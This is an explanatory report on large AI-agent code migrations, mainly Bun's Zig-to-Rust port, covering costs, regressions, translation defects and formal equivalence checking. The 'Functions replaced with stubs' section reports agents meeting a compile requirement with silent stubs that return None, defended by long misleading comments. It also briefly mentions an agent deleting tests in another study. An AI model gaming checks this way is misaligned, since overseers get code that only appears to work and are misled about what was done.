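After the circular dependencies were removed, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents cleared them one crate at a time. For each crate, the workflow ran `cargo check`, which looks for errors without producing a program, and saved the results grouped by file. The agents then fixed the errors in the usual loop.

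Sixteen of these four-agent loops ran at once, using all 64 agents, half of them as reviewers. Each loop had an average of 1,000 errors to deal with. The agents made 1,610 commits in this phase, all on 6 May.

Fixing compiler errors is a convenient task for agents because each error comes with a file and line number, many can be fixed independently, and recompiling shows whether the error is gone. But an agent can also make an error go away without translating any code.

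### Functions replaced with stubs

Sumner asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents achieved this by replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with stubs. A stub has the right name and parameters but doesn't do the work. This one for the DNS function from the previous section is an illustration:

```rust
fn read_label<'a>(_src: &mut &'a [u8]) -> Option<&'a [u8]> {
    // Returning None is safe here because callers already
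    // handle malformed packets, so this can wait until later.
    None
}
```

The compiler accepts this function because `None` is a permitted result. A stub containing `todo!()` would at least panic when called. This one makes every DNS packet look malformed, so someone investigating the failure might look at the network first.

The agents also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation and to have the code fixed instead. He says the stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours.

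A rule about comments won't catch a stub that has no comment, so a team could also have a script list every function whose Rust body is much shorter than the original, or run the test suite and look for functions that no test reaches. At least one placeholder, a provisional size for a block of memory, survived in Bun and caused one of the port's 19 known regressions.

### From the first run to six platforms

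After the code passed `cargo check`, Sumner tried to run `bun --version`, which prints a version number. At first the linker could not join the compiled pieces into one program, and then the program panicked on startup. Once the command worked, the next goal was to run a single test file.

Agents then ran quick checks, called smoke tests, on Bun's subcommands, such as `bun build`. A script saved the stack trace (the list of functions running at the time) from each crash and grouped the traces by subcommand so that agents could fix the crashes. Smoke tests are worth running before the full suite because a crash on startup makes every test fail for the same reason.

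The local test runs ran about 100 random test files at a time, divided among the four worktrees. Some of Bun's tests were hard to run in parallel because they use up all the machine's network connections, write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes. Several took so long in debug builds that they timed out. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner used Linux's controls to limit each run's memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

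For this stage, Anthropic recommends letting only one process rebuild the program. Agents submit fixes, and that process combines them, builds once and reruns the affected tests. If 16 agents each have a fix ready and a build takes five minutes, they wait five minutes for the build instead of the 80 it would take to build each fix in turn.

Bun's continuous integration (CI) system then ran the tests on Linux, macOS and Windows, with two processor types for each. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Linux passed almost a day before Windows. Platforms that had passed sometimes failed again on later builds. All six finally passed on the same build on 14 May, after 135 builds that ran tests.

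Sumner gives these counts for one version of each operating system:

| Platform | Assertions executed | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

An assertion is a single check within a test. The assertion totals here count every time a check ran, so one check inside a loop can count a thousand times. The number of tests is a better guide to how much behaviour the suite covers, and 60,000 is far more than most projects have.

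Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. This matters because an agent removed tests in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Tests could still have been edited, however. One test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully. Either that test or the program had to change before the suite could pass.

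Sumner merged the rewrite after trying several commands himself. He was ready to commit to the Rust version but not yet to release it.

### Time and cost

The work took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports six days, with 99.8% of the tests passing. Bun's CI results begin on 8 May, six days before the merge, which may explain the shorter figure.

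By these counts, the new code is almost twice as long as the old, but the Zig count leaves out comments. Sumner later put the Rust at about 780,000 lines, nearly 50% more than the Zig.

Up to the merge, the models used these amounts of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words or code):

- **New input:** 5.9 billion tokens.
- **Cached input:** 72 billion tokens. This is text that the service had processed in an earlier request, so reading it again costs less.
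- **Output:** 690 million tokens.

At Anthropic's list prices, this comes to the $165,000 mentioned earlier, or 31 cents per line of Zig and about 16 cents per line added.

The models produced about 680 output tokens for each added line. If a line of Rust takes 10 to 15 tokens to write, the code Sumner merged accounts for about 2% of the output. The rest presumably went on reasoning, reviews, repairs and code that later versions replaced. The models also read more than a hundred tokens for every one they produced. A budget based on the expected length of the new program would be far too low.

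Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. At the $280,000 per engineer used in the earlier worked decision, they would have cost $840,000, about five times the rewrite's $165,000. Anthropic compares such projects with a cost of $3 million to $4 million over four years. That makes the saving look much larger, but Sumner's estimate is specific to Bun. The $165,000 doesn't include the servers or Sumner's own time, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing their instructions.

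Sumner doubts that Bun would ever have been rewritten by hand. Three engineers porting code for a year could not have fixed bugs or added features, so the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig code.

Other teams may lose access to their model partway through a project. Gergely Orosz mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time after the merge. A team that keeps its rules and its list of unfinished work in ordinary files can at least continue with another model.

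### Correcting the process instead of the code

When Sumner found a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had led to it and let the agents redo the work. Anthropic presents this as the main lesson of its migrations.

Suppose a kind of rounding appears in 72 files, and a reviewer notices in the fifth that the agents are mistranslating it. Correcting that file by hand doesn't fix the other files already translated, and the agents will repeat the mistake in the rest. If the team instead adds a sentence about the rounding to the porting guide and has the agents retranslate the affected files, that corrects the existing errors, and the agents will translate the remaining files correctly the first time.

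Sumner fixed the problems with the Git commands and the stubs the same way. If he had only restored the lost files and rewritten the stubs, the agents would soon have lost more files and written more stubs.

Krieger went further. He ran his whole migration, changed the rules and workflow based on the results, discarded the code and ran it again, keeping the output of the third run. This would have been impractical when people wrote the code, but a small port is now cheap enough to repeat. To save money, he also had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, do most of the translating. Anthropic suggests keeping the largest models for reviewing and for writing rules that other agents will follow.

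Besides using tokens, regenerating code can introduce mistakes that the old version didn't have, and it invalidates any earlier testing of those files. This hardly mattered while none of Bun's code had run, but once 4,000 test files passed, replacing a whole subsystem would have put much more at risk. So in the later stages, agents patched individual failures. Anthropic recommends going back to the rules only when the same failure appears in many tests.

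The method also depends on somebody noticing a pattern of mistakes. If a mistake occurs once, in a function that no test reaches, nobody has a reason to change the guide. For such mistakes, improving the process means writing better tests.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub used agents for a port of similar size but organised the work very differently. Stephen Toub led the port, which moved the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust, and published an account of it in September 2026. The runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding assistant, including in Visual Studio and VS Code.

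| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the new code | 1,009,272 lines added | More than 800,000 lines |
| Order of work | Everything at once, then one merge | Piece by piece, in 128 merged changes |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | Sumner | Toub, with help from teammates |
| Cost of the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

Per line of new code, the two cost almost the same, at 16 cents for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. Copilot took about nine times as long.

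Toub's team replaced parts of the running TypeScript program with Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the Rust and TypeScript code communicated through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code. According to Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, the existing end-to-end tests ran against the replacement code throughout.

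The merged changes averaged about 6,300 lines of Rust each. If a test began to fail after a merge, the cause was probably in those lines. When Bun first ran its tests, by contrast, the cause of a failure could be anywhere in several hundred thousand lines.

Toub also isolated his agents more than Sumner did. Each session had its own worktree and branch, so no agent could discard another's changes. He used 15 child sessions on separate branches to port the code that coordinates Copilot's sessions. Someone then has to merge the branches, but that is easier than dealing with agents overwriting each other's files.

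GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the connections to other languages and reviewed the work. Downie also credits engineers with helping on builds. Toub himself says a single developer did most of the port in a few months, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

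The rest of the team kept adding features while the port went on, and GitHub kept releasing new versions. A gradual port makes this possible because each part of the program has only one current version. Once a part has moved to Rust, developers add features to it there. They need to copy changes across only for the parts that agents are currently translating. Bun had two complete versions for only 11 days, until the merge. If its port had taken 14 weeks, keeping the Rust version up to date with the Zig version could have become a large job.

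Sumner's objection to temporary code still applies to the gradual method. Every call between TypeScript and Rust has to convert its data, and the team has to write and test those conversions and eventually remove many of them. GitHub had a ready-made interface between the two languages. Bun's Zig code passed pointers freely between subsystems, so a boundary between Zig and Rust would probably have needed far more conversion code.

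A team without a test suite like Bun's would usually do better to follow GitHub's order, because it could then release each part to users and learn from their complaints before translating the next.

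## Errors that compile and pass the tests

Bun's Rust version compiled and passed every test on six platforms before Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026. By 8 July he knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old program and failed in the new one) and had fixed them all. He explains four in the post that Willison relayed, and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

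### Four of Bun's regressions

One regression involved an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes is always true. Bun's development server keeps a record of files for reloading, and the Zig code added a file to this record inside an assertion about the file's position. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```rust
assert(graph.add(file) == expected);         // Zig
debug_assert!(graph.add(file) == expected);  // Rust
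```

Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so if its argument includes a call that adds a file, the program adds the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` normally runs only in debug builds, the slower versions that developers use for testing. The compiler removes the whole line from the release version, including the call, so that version never adds the file.

As a result, hot reloading, which updates a running web page when its code changes, broke in some React projects. Debug builds still worked, so tests on them would have passed. A test on the release build would have caught the error only with the right kind of React project and the right file change. The safe version adds the file on one line and checks its position on the next.

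Another regression involved text files that use two bytes for most characters. These files normally have an even number of bytes, but a download that stops early, for example, can leave a stray byte at the end. Bun's Zig code ignored the stray byte when converting the text. The Rust code called a library function that does the same conversion but panics if a byte is left over, so reading such a file crashed the whole process. Bun's tests presumably used only files with an even number of bytes.

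The third case combined a new mistake with an old one. Bun stores long file names in a table that grows by adding blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version, but an agent left a temporary value of 64 in the Rust. Sumner's figures fit a table that starts with room for 8,192 names and can add 4,095 blocks:

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 ≈ 8.4 million names in Zig

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names in Rust

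Some real projects need more than 270,272 names. When they filled the last block, the Rust version of Bun tried to use a position just past the end of its list of blocks, and panicked. The Zig code had the same off-by-one error, but a project would have needed 8.4 million names to reach it. The macOS and Linux builds of the Zig code had no bounds checks, so they would have written past the end of the list. A test would have needed hundreds of thousands of long file names to catch the error in the Rust version.

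In the last published case, Bun displayed an extra letter. Bun's code marks coloured text with codes such as `<r>`, which resets the colour. The Zig version replaced these codes at compile time, before the program filled in any package names. The Rust version filled in the names first and then searched the finished text for codes. One command prints package names as clickable links, which end in a backslash. The backslash came right before an `<r>`, so the search did not handle the code correctly, and the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. To catch this, a test would have had to compare the exact text on an interactive screen.

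A team that knows these patterns can use a script to list every `debug_assert!` that contains a function call, every conversion that may panic, and every placeholder an agent left behind.

The block size was one of many leftovers in Bun. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents worked through 2,327 markers in the merged code. About 495 of them led to a real fix or a postponed check. For example, a function that should have opened a web page never started the browser, and one kind of lookup table panicked on keys longer than 256 bytes. The test suite had passed despite these errors.

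### Cleanup, shared objects and "impossible" errors

During the port, Bun's agents also compared the structure of the Zig and Rust versions and listed 26 differences. Sumner's team deleted the list just before the merge, but michaellady (2026) recovered it and, with help from research agents, analysed it in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*.

Ten of the differences concerned cleanup, which Zig does only on request and Rust can do automatically. The program leaks memory if the translator leaves out the automatic version, and may free the same memory twice if the translator keeps both.

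Seven involved objects that several parts of Bun share. A counter records how many parts still use each object, and Bun frees the object when the counter reaches zero. In Zig, handing an object to JavaScript also transferred the caller's place in the count to JavaScript. The Rust function added one to the count instead, so after a line-by-line translation the counter never returned to zero. In one case, a program that kept starting other programs would leak a file handle each time, until the operating system refused to open any more files. A short test would pass because it starts too few programs to reach that limit.

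The other nine involved errors that could not happen in Zig. Some Zig functions were declared as able to fail but never did, so their callers marked the error as unreachable. The agents gave the Rust versions of these functions real ways to fail, and the "unreachable" errors became panics. One function that converts text for Windows file paths had about ten such callers. michaellady counted 672 places in the merged code that panic with the message "unreachable", but doesn't know how many of them a user could trigger.

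Bun's developers used the list to fix problems before the merge. michaellady confirmed fixes for two of the four most serious differences and did not check the other two in detail.

### Errors that come from C

C's handling of numbers, pointers and failures causes further problems. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) collects examples found by running the published output of 11 translators against the original programs.

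One C function packs four bytes into a single number by shifting the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. C widens each byte before shifting it, so the result fits. The Rust translation shifted each byte before widening it, using an operation that leaves an eight-bit number unchanged when the shift is 8, 16 or 24. As a result, the function just added the four bytes. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returned 337 instead of 775,475,992. A test in which only the first byte was above zero would have passed.

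Overflow also differs for unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative. In C, an unsigned number that grows too large wraps round to zero and continues from there, and many checksums depend on this. In Rust, unsigned overflow panics in debug builds, like signed overflow, so the translation may fail in testing and work after release, the reverse of the `debug_assert!` case. Hassnain found one translated multiplication that panicked because the team had turned on overflow checks in the release build. To keep the C behaviour in every build, the translator must write `wrapping_mul` for a multiplication.

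Some C programs rely on undefined behaviour every time they run. The command `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, adds zero to a null pointer whenever it reads input, and the C17 standard doesn't define the result. By that standard, a translation that crashes whenever it reads input is as correct as any other. One Rust version did crash, and Hassnain didn't count this as a defect. But people use `uniq` every day, and it works because real C compilers handle the addition harmlessly, so a team replacing it has to treat what those compilers do as the specification.

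A C pointer can carry information that the Rust type replacing it leaves out. A C library for reading spreadsheets can be set to return a null pointer for an empty field without quotation marks, so programs can tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. In a customer database, the first might mean that nobody asked for a phone number and the second that the customer has none. GPT-4o's translation used a slice, which can't be null, so the two became identical. Another translation ignored a separate length parameter, presumably because a Rust slice already has a length. When called to append one letter of "hello", it appended the whole word.

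Models can also leave out a line. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) describes a function that reads settings such as `option=value`. The Rust version lacked the line that moves past the equals sign, so it returned the name as `option=`.

### Panics in place of error codes

C functions usually report failure by returning a special value such as −1, and the caller decides what to do next. A translation can lose that decision:

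```c
int port = parse_port(text);  // -1 if the text isn't a number
if (port < 0) port = 80;
```

```rust
let port: u16 = text.parse().unwrap();
```

`unwrap` returns the value from a successful result and panics if the result is an error. Both versions return 8080 for the text "8080". For "abc", the C program falls back to port 80, while the Rust program panics. If the text comes from a network request, an attacker may be able to shut down the service by sending "abc". The Rust is memory-safe and shorter than the C, so a reviewer might prefer it.

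These panics occur in practice. One translation of the compression program bzip2 panics on a one-byte file. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.2 (September 2026) list a panic that occurred while installing packages when a stored code for a package name didn't match the name. It is unclear from the notes whether the port introduced this panic. A team can find many such panics by searching for `unwrap` and `expect` and testing each call with bad input.

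### Changes in order and timing

A translation can produce all the right results in the wrong order. Rust's standard hash map, for example, lists its entries in an order that can change each time the program runs. If the original C program always printed its entries in the same order, someone's script may depend on that order. A test with only one entry can't detect the change.

Bun 1.4.2 also fixed an error in the order of events. A worker, which runs code alongside the main program, should send an "online" event before anything else. In version 1.4.1 that event didn't come first, so a library that waited for it before listening for messages missed the first message and hung. A test that only checked whether both the event and the message arrived would have passed. Again, the release notes don't link this error to the port.

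The compiler can cause timing errors too. In the release build, one of Bun's loops checked only once whether to stop, so it could run forever. Bun's agents found this by reading the machine code.

### How often published translations are wrong

Hassnain found defects in the output of all 11 translators, including ACTOR, C2SaferRust and SACTOR from the earlier comparison of methods. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. To exclude differences caused by faults in the original C, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C showed no undefined behaviour on that input.

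The translators' checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of these, the published check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. The table gives examples.

| Translator | C program | Rust translation | Why the check missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Returns 15 as the third hexagonal number | Returns 9 | The fuzzer had no saved inputs to run, and the model checker never reached the comparison |
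| C2SaferRust | `head` prints the whole of a short file | Drops the end of the file | The test sent the output to a device that always reports a full disk |
| Syzygy | Writes a final block when compressing an empty file | Writes nothing | All of the million random inputs had at least 10 characters |
| RustMap | Writes a normal bzip2 file | Puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start | The check ran a recovery tool on the file before reading it |
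| His2Trans | Appends one letter | Appends the whole word | None of its 14 tests called the function |

Hassnain found defects in 48 of 305 functions from VERT (16%), 5 of 34 translations from SACTOR (15%) and 6 of 286 from a system called FLOURINE (2%). FLOURINE's own check had rejected all six, but its developers published them as successes.

These rates come from translations that research teams happened to publish, often made with older models, so they don't predict how a current agent would do. They are also likely to be too low, because the tests miss bugs. When Hassnain planted bugs in the translations, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. The total of 160 defects is approximate, because a language model grouped the differences into defects and a person checked only a small sample. The finding about the checks is more useful to a team planning a rewrite.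 Of the 34 translators in Hassnain's wider survey, only one had checks that its developers had tried on translations they knew to be wrong.

Tests with good coverage can still miss errors. *SEDCoT* (2026) compares two sets of tests for programs translated from COBOL to C. A language model wrote one set, and symbolic execution, which works out inputs from the conditions in the code, produced the other. Both sets ran about the same share of the code, but the model tended to choose ordinary inputs such as "hello" and missed errors that the more unusual inputs from symbolic execution exposed.

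### Old flaws that survive the translation

*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) used six models to translate 2,653 C programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. With the best model, GPT-4o, 54% of the translations passed the tests at first and 80% passed after repeated repairs. GPT-4o's repairs made 522 of 558 broken translations compile, but only 43% of those then passed the tests. All six models are old now, and current ones would make fewer mistakes.

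The team also ran a model checker on the original C and found 10,375 flaws, nearly four per program. It then examined what had happened to two kinds, arithmetic overflows and null pointers. The other rows of the table follow from Rust's rules.

| Flaw in the C program | Number found | In the Rust translation |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow or array position out of range | 6,209 | Panics in safe Rust |
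| Arithmetic overflow | 2,859 | Often still there |
| Use of a null pointer | 753 | Still possible in unsafe code |
| Division by zero | 196 | Panics for whole numbers |

Arithmetic overflow survives translation because the same calculation is legal in both languages. If a program multiplies 50,000 by 50,000 as 32-bit signed numbers, an ordinary Rust release build returns −1,794,967,296. Rust has functions such as `checked_mul` that report the overflow instead, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used any of them. Farrukh and colleagues checked these flaws by hand but don't report what share survived.

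Their null-pointer example comes from a program that keeps a sorted list of keys. To insert a key, the program first moves the later ones along, starting from the end. GPT-4o translated the loop like this:

```rust
// C:  for (i = count; i > position; i--)
for i in (count..position).rev()
```

A Rust range that starts with the higher number is empty, even when reversed. With one key in the list and a new one to insert at position 0, GPT-4o's loop for moving keys had the range `1..0`. The program therefore moved nothing, left a null pointer in the list and crashed when it later used that pointer. The loop should use `(position + 1..=count).rev()`. A test that inserts keys in increasing order passes with either version, because no keys need to move. Three automatic checkers for Rust also reported no problem. Farrukh and colleagues present this as a flaw carried over from the C code, but the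 crash they describe comes from GPT-4o's loop.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. He thinks teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, which he says Bun's team didn't do. Kelley isn't neutral either, since his relationship with Sumner had broken down. The two also disagree about whether Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner says it did so around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything.

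A list of bugs in released software is a poor measure of its tests, because it includes only the bugs they missed. Suppose Bun's test suite catches 90% of mistakes. If Bun's developers made 1,000 mistakes in Zig over the years, the suite would have caught 900 before release, and users would have found the other 100. If agents then made 2,000 mistakes in the translation, the same suite would catch 1,800. Bun's suite did catch many mistakes in the translation, since 972 test files failed on the first full run.

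A test suite can detect changed behaviour but miss faults already in the original code. The Zig code for reading CSS, the language for styling web pages, accepted the word `small-caps` at one point in a font setting only if it had already read such a word, so some valid settings failed. An agent wrote in a comment that this was probably a bug, but copied it into the Rust code. No test covered the bug, so the suite passed in both languages.

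This argument doesn't make up for gaps in the suite. In the example, 200 translation errors would still reach users, and they would tend to be in the same poorly tested code as the old bugs. Besides running the suite, Sumner had agents review every line, and he read a lot of the code himself.

The Rust compiler is the other part of the answer. Many of Bun's old bugs involved using memory after freeing it or freeing it twice, which the compiler rejects in safe Rust. It doesn't reject memory leaks, but Rust's automatic cleanup makes them less likely. When Sumner built the same project 2,000 times in one process, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the last Zig version but levelled off at 609 MB in the Rust one. Prisma, which hosts applications on Bun, reproduced a different leak. The Zig version passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds of a test script, while the Rust version stayed below 120 MB for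 4,096 rounds.

Some of this improvement came from Sumner's team improving its leak detection, which it could have done in Zig. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) notes that a thorough restructuring of the Zig code might have helped too, and that nobody knows whether that or the rewrite would have cost less. Compiling the code also doesn't settle Kelley's question about new mistakes, because all four published regressions were in code that compiled.

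The 19 regressions support Kelley in one respect, since about 60,000 tests and two reviewing agents per change missed all of them. The 495 fixes and postponed checks suggest that there were many more. The team also changed some tests to suit the new program. According to michaellady, it adjusted the limits in the tests of deeply nested files during the last two days before the merge.

On the other hand, 19 regressions in about 780,000 lines, or one per 41,000 lines, is very few for a complete rewrite. An ordinary update, Bun 1.4.1, introduced at least two. Sumner also says the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version. Claude Code, a widely used program, had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, and he says hardly anyone noticed.

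But the count of 19 dates from 8 July, when most people who used Bun directly were still on the Zig version. The stable Rust release came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features, so its quiet switch is weak evidence about the rest. Users would mostly have found errors in rarely used features after August, once many more people were running the Rust version on their own projects.

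## Proving that the new program behaves like the old one

The tests missed the errors in the previous section because nobody had compared the two programs' results on an input that would reveal them. Even after a million random runs without a failure, the new program could still fail about three times in a million uses. A proof can cover every input at once because it involves reasoning about the code instead of running it.

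Translation validation proves each translation correct separately, so it works no matter who or what wrote the Rust code. Proving the translator itself correct would cover every translation it produces, but nobody knows how to do this for a language model.

### Refinement

For this purpose, researchers usually replace behavioural equivalence with a slightly different relation, called refinement. A behaviour is one complete run of a program as seen from outside: everything it reads and writes, in order, and its final result. If Beh(*S*, *x*) is the set of all behaviours that the old program *S* may show on input *x*, the new program *T* refines *S* when

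Beh(*T*, *x*) ⊆ Beh(*S*, *x*) for every input *x*.

The new program must never do anything that the old one wasn't allowed to do. If the old program has only one possible behaviour for each input, the new one must produce the same result.

Strict equality and refinement differ when the old program can behave in more than one way. For example, C doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call. If the first argument prints "a" and the second prints "b", the C program may print "ab" or "ba". Rust evaluates arguments from left to right, so the translated program always prints "ab". Refinement accepts this translation because "ab" is one of the C program's possible outputs, but strict equality rejects it because the Rust program can't also print "ba".

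Undefined behaviour is the extreme case, because Beh(*S*, *x*) then contains every possible behaviour, including whatever the Rust program does. Strict equality would require the Rust program to be capable of every behaviour too, and people move to safe Rust to prevent that.

Refinement works in one direction only. If the C program has a defined result for some input and the Rust panics, the translation fails. If program *X* refines *Y* and *Y* refines *Z*, then *X* refines *Z*. When the compilers are correct, their output refines their source code, so a proof about code halfway through compilation also covers the finished program.

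### A proof for a short function

This C function adds up an array:

```c
int sum(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

An agent might translate it like this:

```rust
fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    for &x in a {
        total = total.wrapping_add(x);
    }
    total
}
```

Suppose both functions receive the same numbers, and the C caller passes the array's true length. The proof follows the two loops side by side and shows that before every pass, both functions have added the same first *i* numbers and their totals are equal. This statement is called the invariant.

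1. At the start, *i* is 0 and both totals are 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the next number is *x* and the total plus *x* fits in 32 bits, both programs store the same new total. The invariant then holds for *i* + 1.
3. If the total plus *x* doesn't fit, the C program's behaviour is undefined. Anything the Rust does is now permitted, so there is nothing left to prove in this case.
4. Both loops stop after *n* numbers and return the same total.

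Step 2 works for any *i*, so the proof covers arrays of every length.

The C code overflows on the array [2147483647, 1], while the Rust code returns −2147483648. Refinement allows this result, and would also allow a panic or a result of 0.

Now suppose the Rust version adds the numbers from last to first and panics on overflow. For the array −1, 1, 2,147,483,647, the C total goes from −1 to 0 to 2,147,483,647 without overflowing. The Rust version starts by adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 and panics, so it isn't a refinement. With `wrapping_add`, the total would wrap around twice and end at the right value. That version is correct, but its proof needs a different invariant because the two programs no longer add the same numbers first. Finding an invariant is often the hard part of proving that a loop is correct.

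### Bounded checking against a mechanical translation

The Claude 2 experiment in the first section used a tool that avoids invariants by limiting how often a loop may run. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, describe these steps:

1. A compiler turns the C program into WebAssembly, a low-level code that browsers can run. A rule-based program called rWasm turns the WebAssembly into Rust, which becomes the oracle. It is almost unreadable and can be more than ten times as long as a model's translation.
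2. A language model writes a readable Rust version.
3. VERT runs both versions on random inputs for up to 120 seconds.
4. A model checker called Kani looks for differences within a fixed number of loop passes.
5. Kani raises that number until it can show that no run of the program goes further.

If a check finds an input on which the versions differ, VERT gives that input to the model and asks for a new translation, up to 20 times.

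Kani treats the input as an unknown and works out a formula for each program's result. A solver then searches for values that make the two formulas differ. With a limit of 14 passes, Kani could check `sum` on all arrays of up to 14 numbers, but it would miss an error that needs a fifteenth pass to appear. Step 5 would never finish, because an array can always be longer.

This problem largely explains why only 15 of the 193 C translations that passed step 4 also passed step 5. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% contained an explicit loop over their input. However, the counterexamples were very useful to the model. Without them, only 29 translations passed step 4.

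Code that uses pointers heavily was harder to check. Of 14 such pieces that Yang and colleagues took from real C projects, only two passed the bounded check. They then tried to prove five that had passed the random tests but not the bounded check, using Verus, a verifier for which a person writes the invariants. They succeeded with three, including a 15-line function that reads a number from text, which needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

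### Heimdall and small kernel programs

Checking every path is more practical when a program's loops have to end. Linux can load small programs called eBPF programs into its kernel, for example to filter network packets or record which files a process opens. The kernel rejects any program that it can't show will end.

In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate 115 of these programs from C to Rust. Both languages compile to eBPF bytecode, so Heimdall compares the two bytecode programs and doesn't have to reconcile C's rules with Rust's.

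Suppose a filter drops packets longer than 1,500 bytes. Symbolic execution treats the length as an unknown and finds two paths:

- **Length over 1,500:** return "drop".
- **Length 1,500 or less:** return "pass".

If the Rust version drops packets of 1,500 bytes or more but the original doesn't drop 1,500-byte packets, a solver called Z3 finds the input 1,500, and the agent gets it as a counterexample. If Z3 shows that no input makes the programs behave differently, they are equivalent under Heimdall's assumptions. Heimdall also compares the messages each program sends and the final contents of its maps, which are tables that eBPF programs share with other software.

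Heimdall verified 109 of the 115 translations completely and three partly. The other three had too many paths to verify. The verified programs took an average of 17.7 minutes and cost an average of $3.04 each, including translation.

On a harder set of 51 programs, Dasu and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.6 but without Heimdall's checks. All 51 translations compiled and the kernel accepted 49, but only 11 were equivalent to the originals. With Heimdall, the same agent produced 50 equivalent translations. Some of the differences may not have mattered to users. Across all the models and settings, about a quarter of the equivalence failures came from storing data in a global variable in one version and in a map in the other.

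Heimdall's proofs depend on two large assumptions: every call to a kernel helper function succeeds, and reading uninitialised memory gives zero. The proofs therefore won't reveal errors in how a translation handles failed calls.

Dasu and colleagues chose these assumptions so that the Rust could be safer than the C. The C program `bashreadline` fills in part of an 84-byte record but sends all of it, including old kernel data in the unused bytes. That data can reveal kernel addresses that Linux hides from attackers. The Rust version sets the unused bytes to zero. Under the second assumption, the C version does too, so the two are equivalent.

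Other bugs affect ordinary runs, and the proof fails because the Rust doesn't reproduce them. In `biostacks`, the C code cut off long names because it used the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of a name (16 bytes). A model has to classify each such difference as a bug in the C or a mistake in the translation. If it reports a bug in the C and a developer accepts the report, the developer has to correct the C before Heimdall can prove the two programs equivalent. The project found nine bugs in the C programs this way, and their developers have fixed eight.

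### Proofs about LLVM code

Ordinary C and Rust programs don't compile to eBPF, but the C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler rustc both produce LLVM IR, an intermediate code that they then turn into machine instructions. In November, *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) introduced R2C2, which proves refinement between the LLVM IR of the C program and that of its Rust translation, without limiting the number of loop iterations.

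R2C2 uses Rocq, formerly called Coq. This is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Kim and colleagues proved the parts that all translations share in advance, leaving one part for each new program:

1. An agent matches the arguments of the C function with those of the Rust function.
2. The two compilers produce LLVM IR.
3. R2C2 generates a proof with a gap for the part specific to this program.
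4. A second agent fills the gap.
5. Rocq checks the proof, and R2C2 checks that the agent hasn't added any unproved assumptions.

Rocq rejects any wrong step in a proof, so users don't have to trust the agent that writes it. If the agent reports that the translation is wrong, it has to supply an input on which the two programs behave differently, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

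Kim and colleagues' main example looks for duplicates in an array. The C function copies the numbers into a local array, sorts them and compares neighbours. The Rust version does the same with a `Vec`, a growable array that also stores its length and capacity. The two layouts in memory differ, so the proof describes both as the same list. Both programs hold the original list after copying and the same sorted list after sorting. The loop invariant is that both programs are about to compare the same pair. They then both find a duplicate, both run out of pairs, or both move on to the next pair.

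The C function also has undefined behaviour if its local array is too big for the stack. As with the overflow in `sum`, the proof doesn't have to cover what happens after that.

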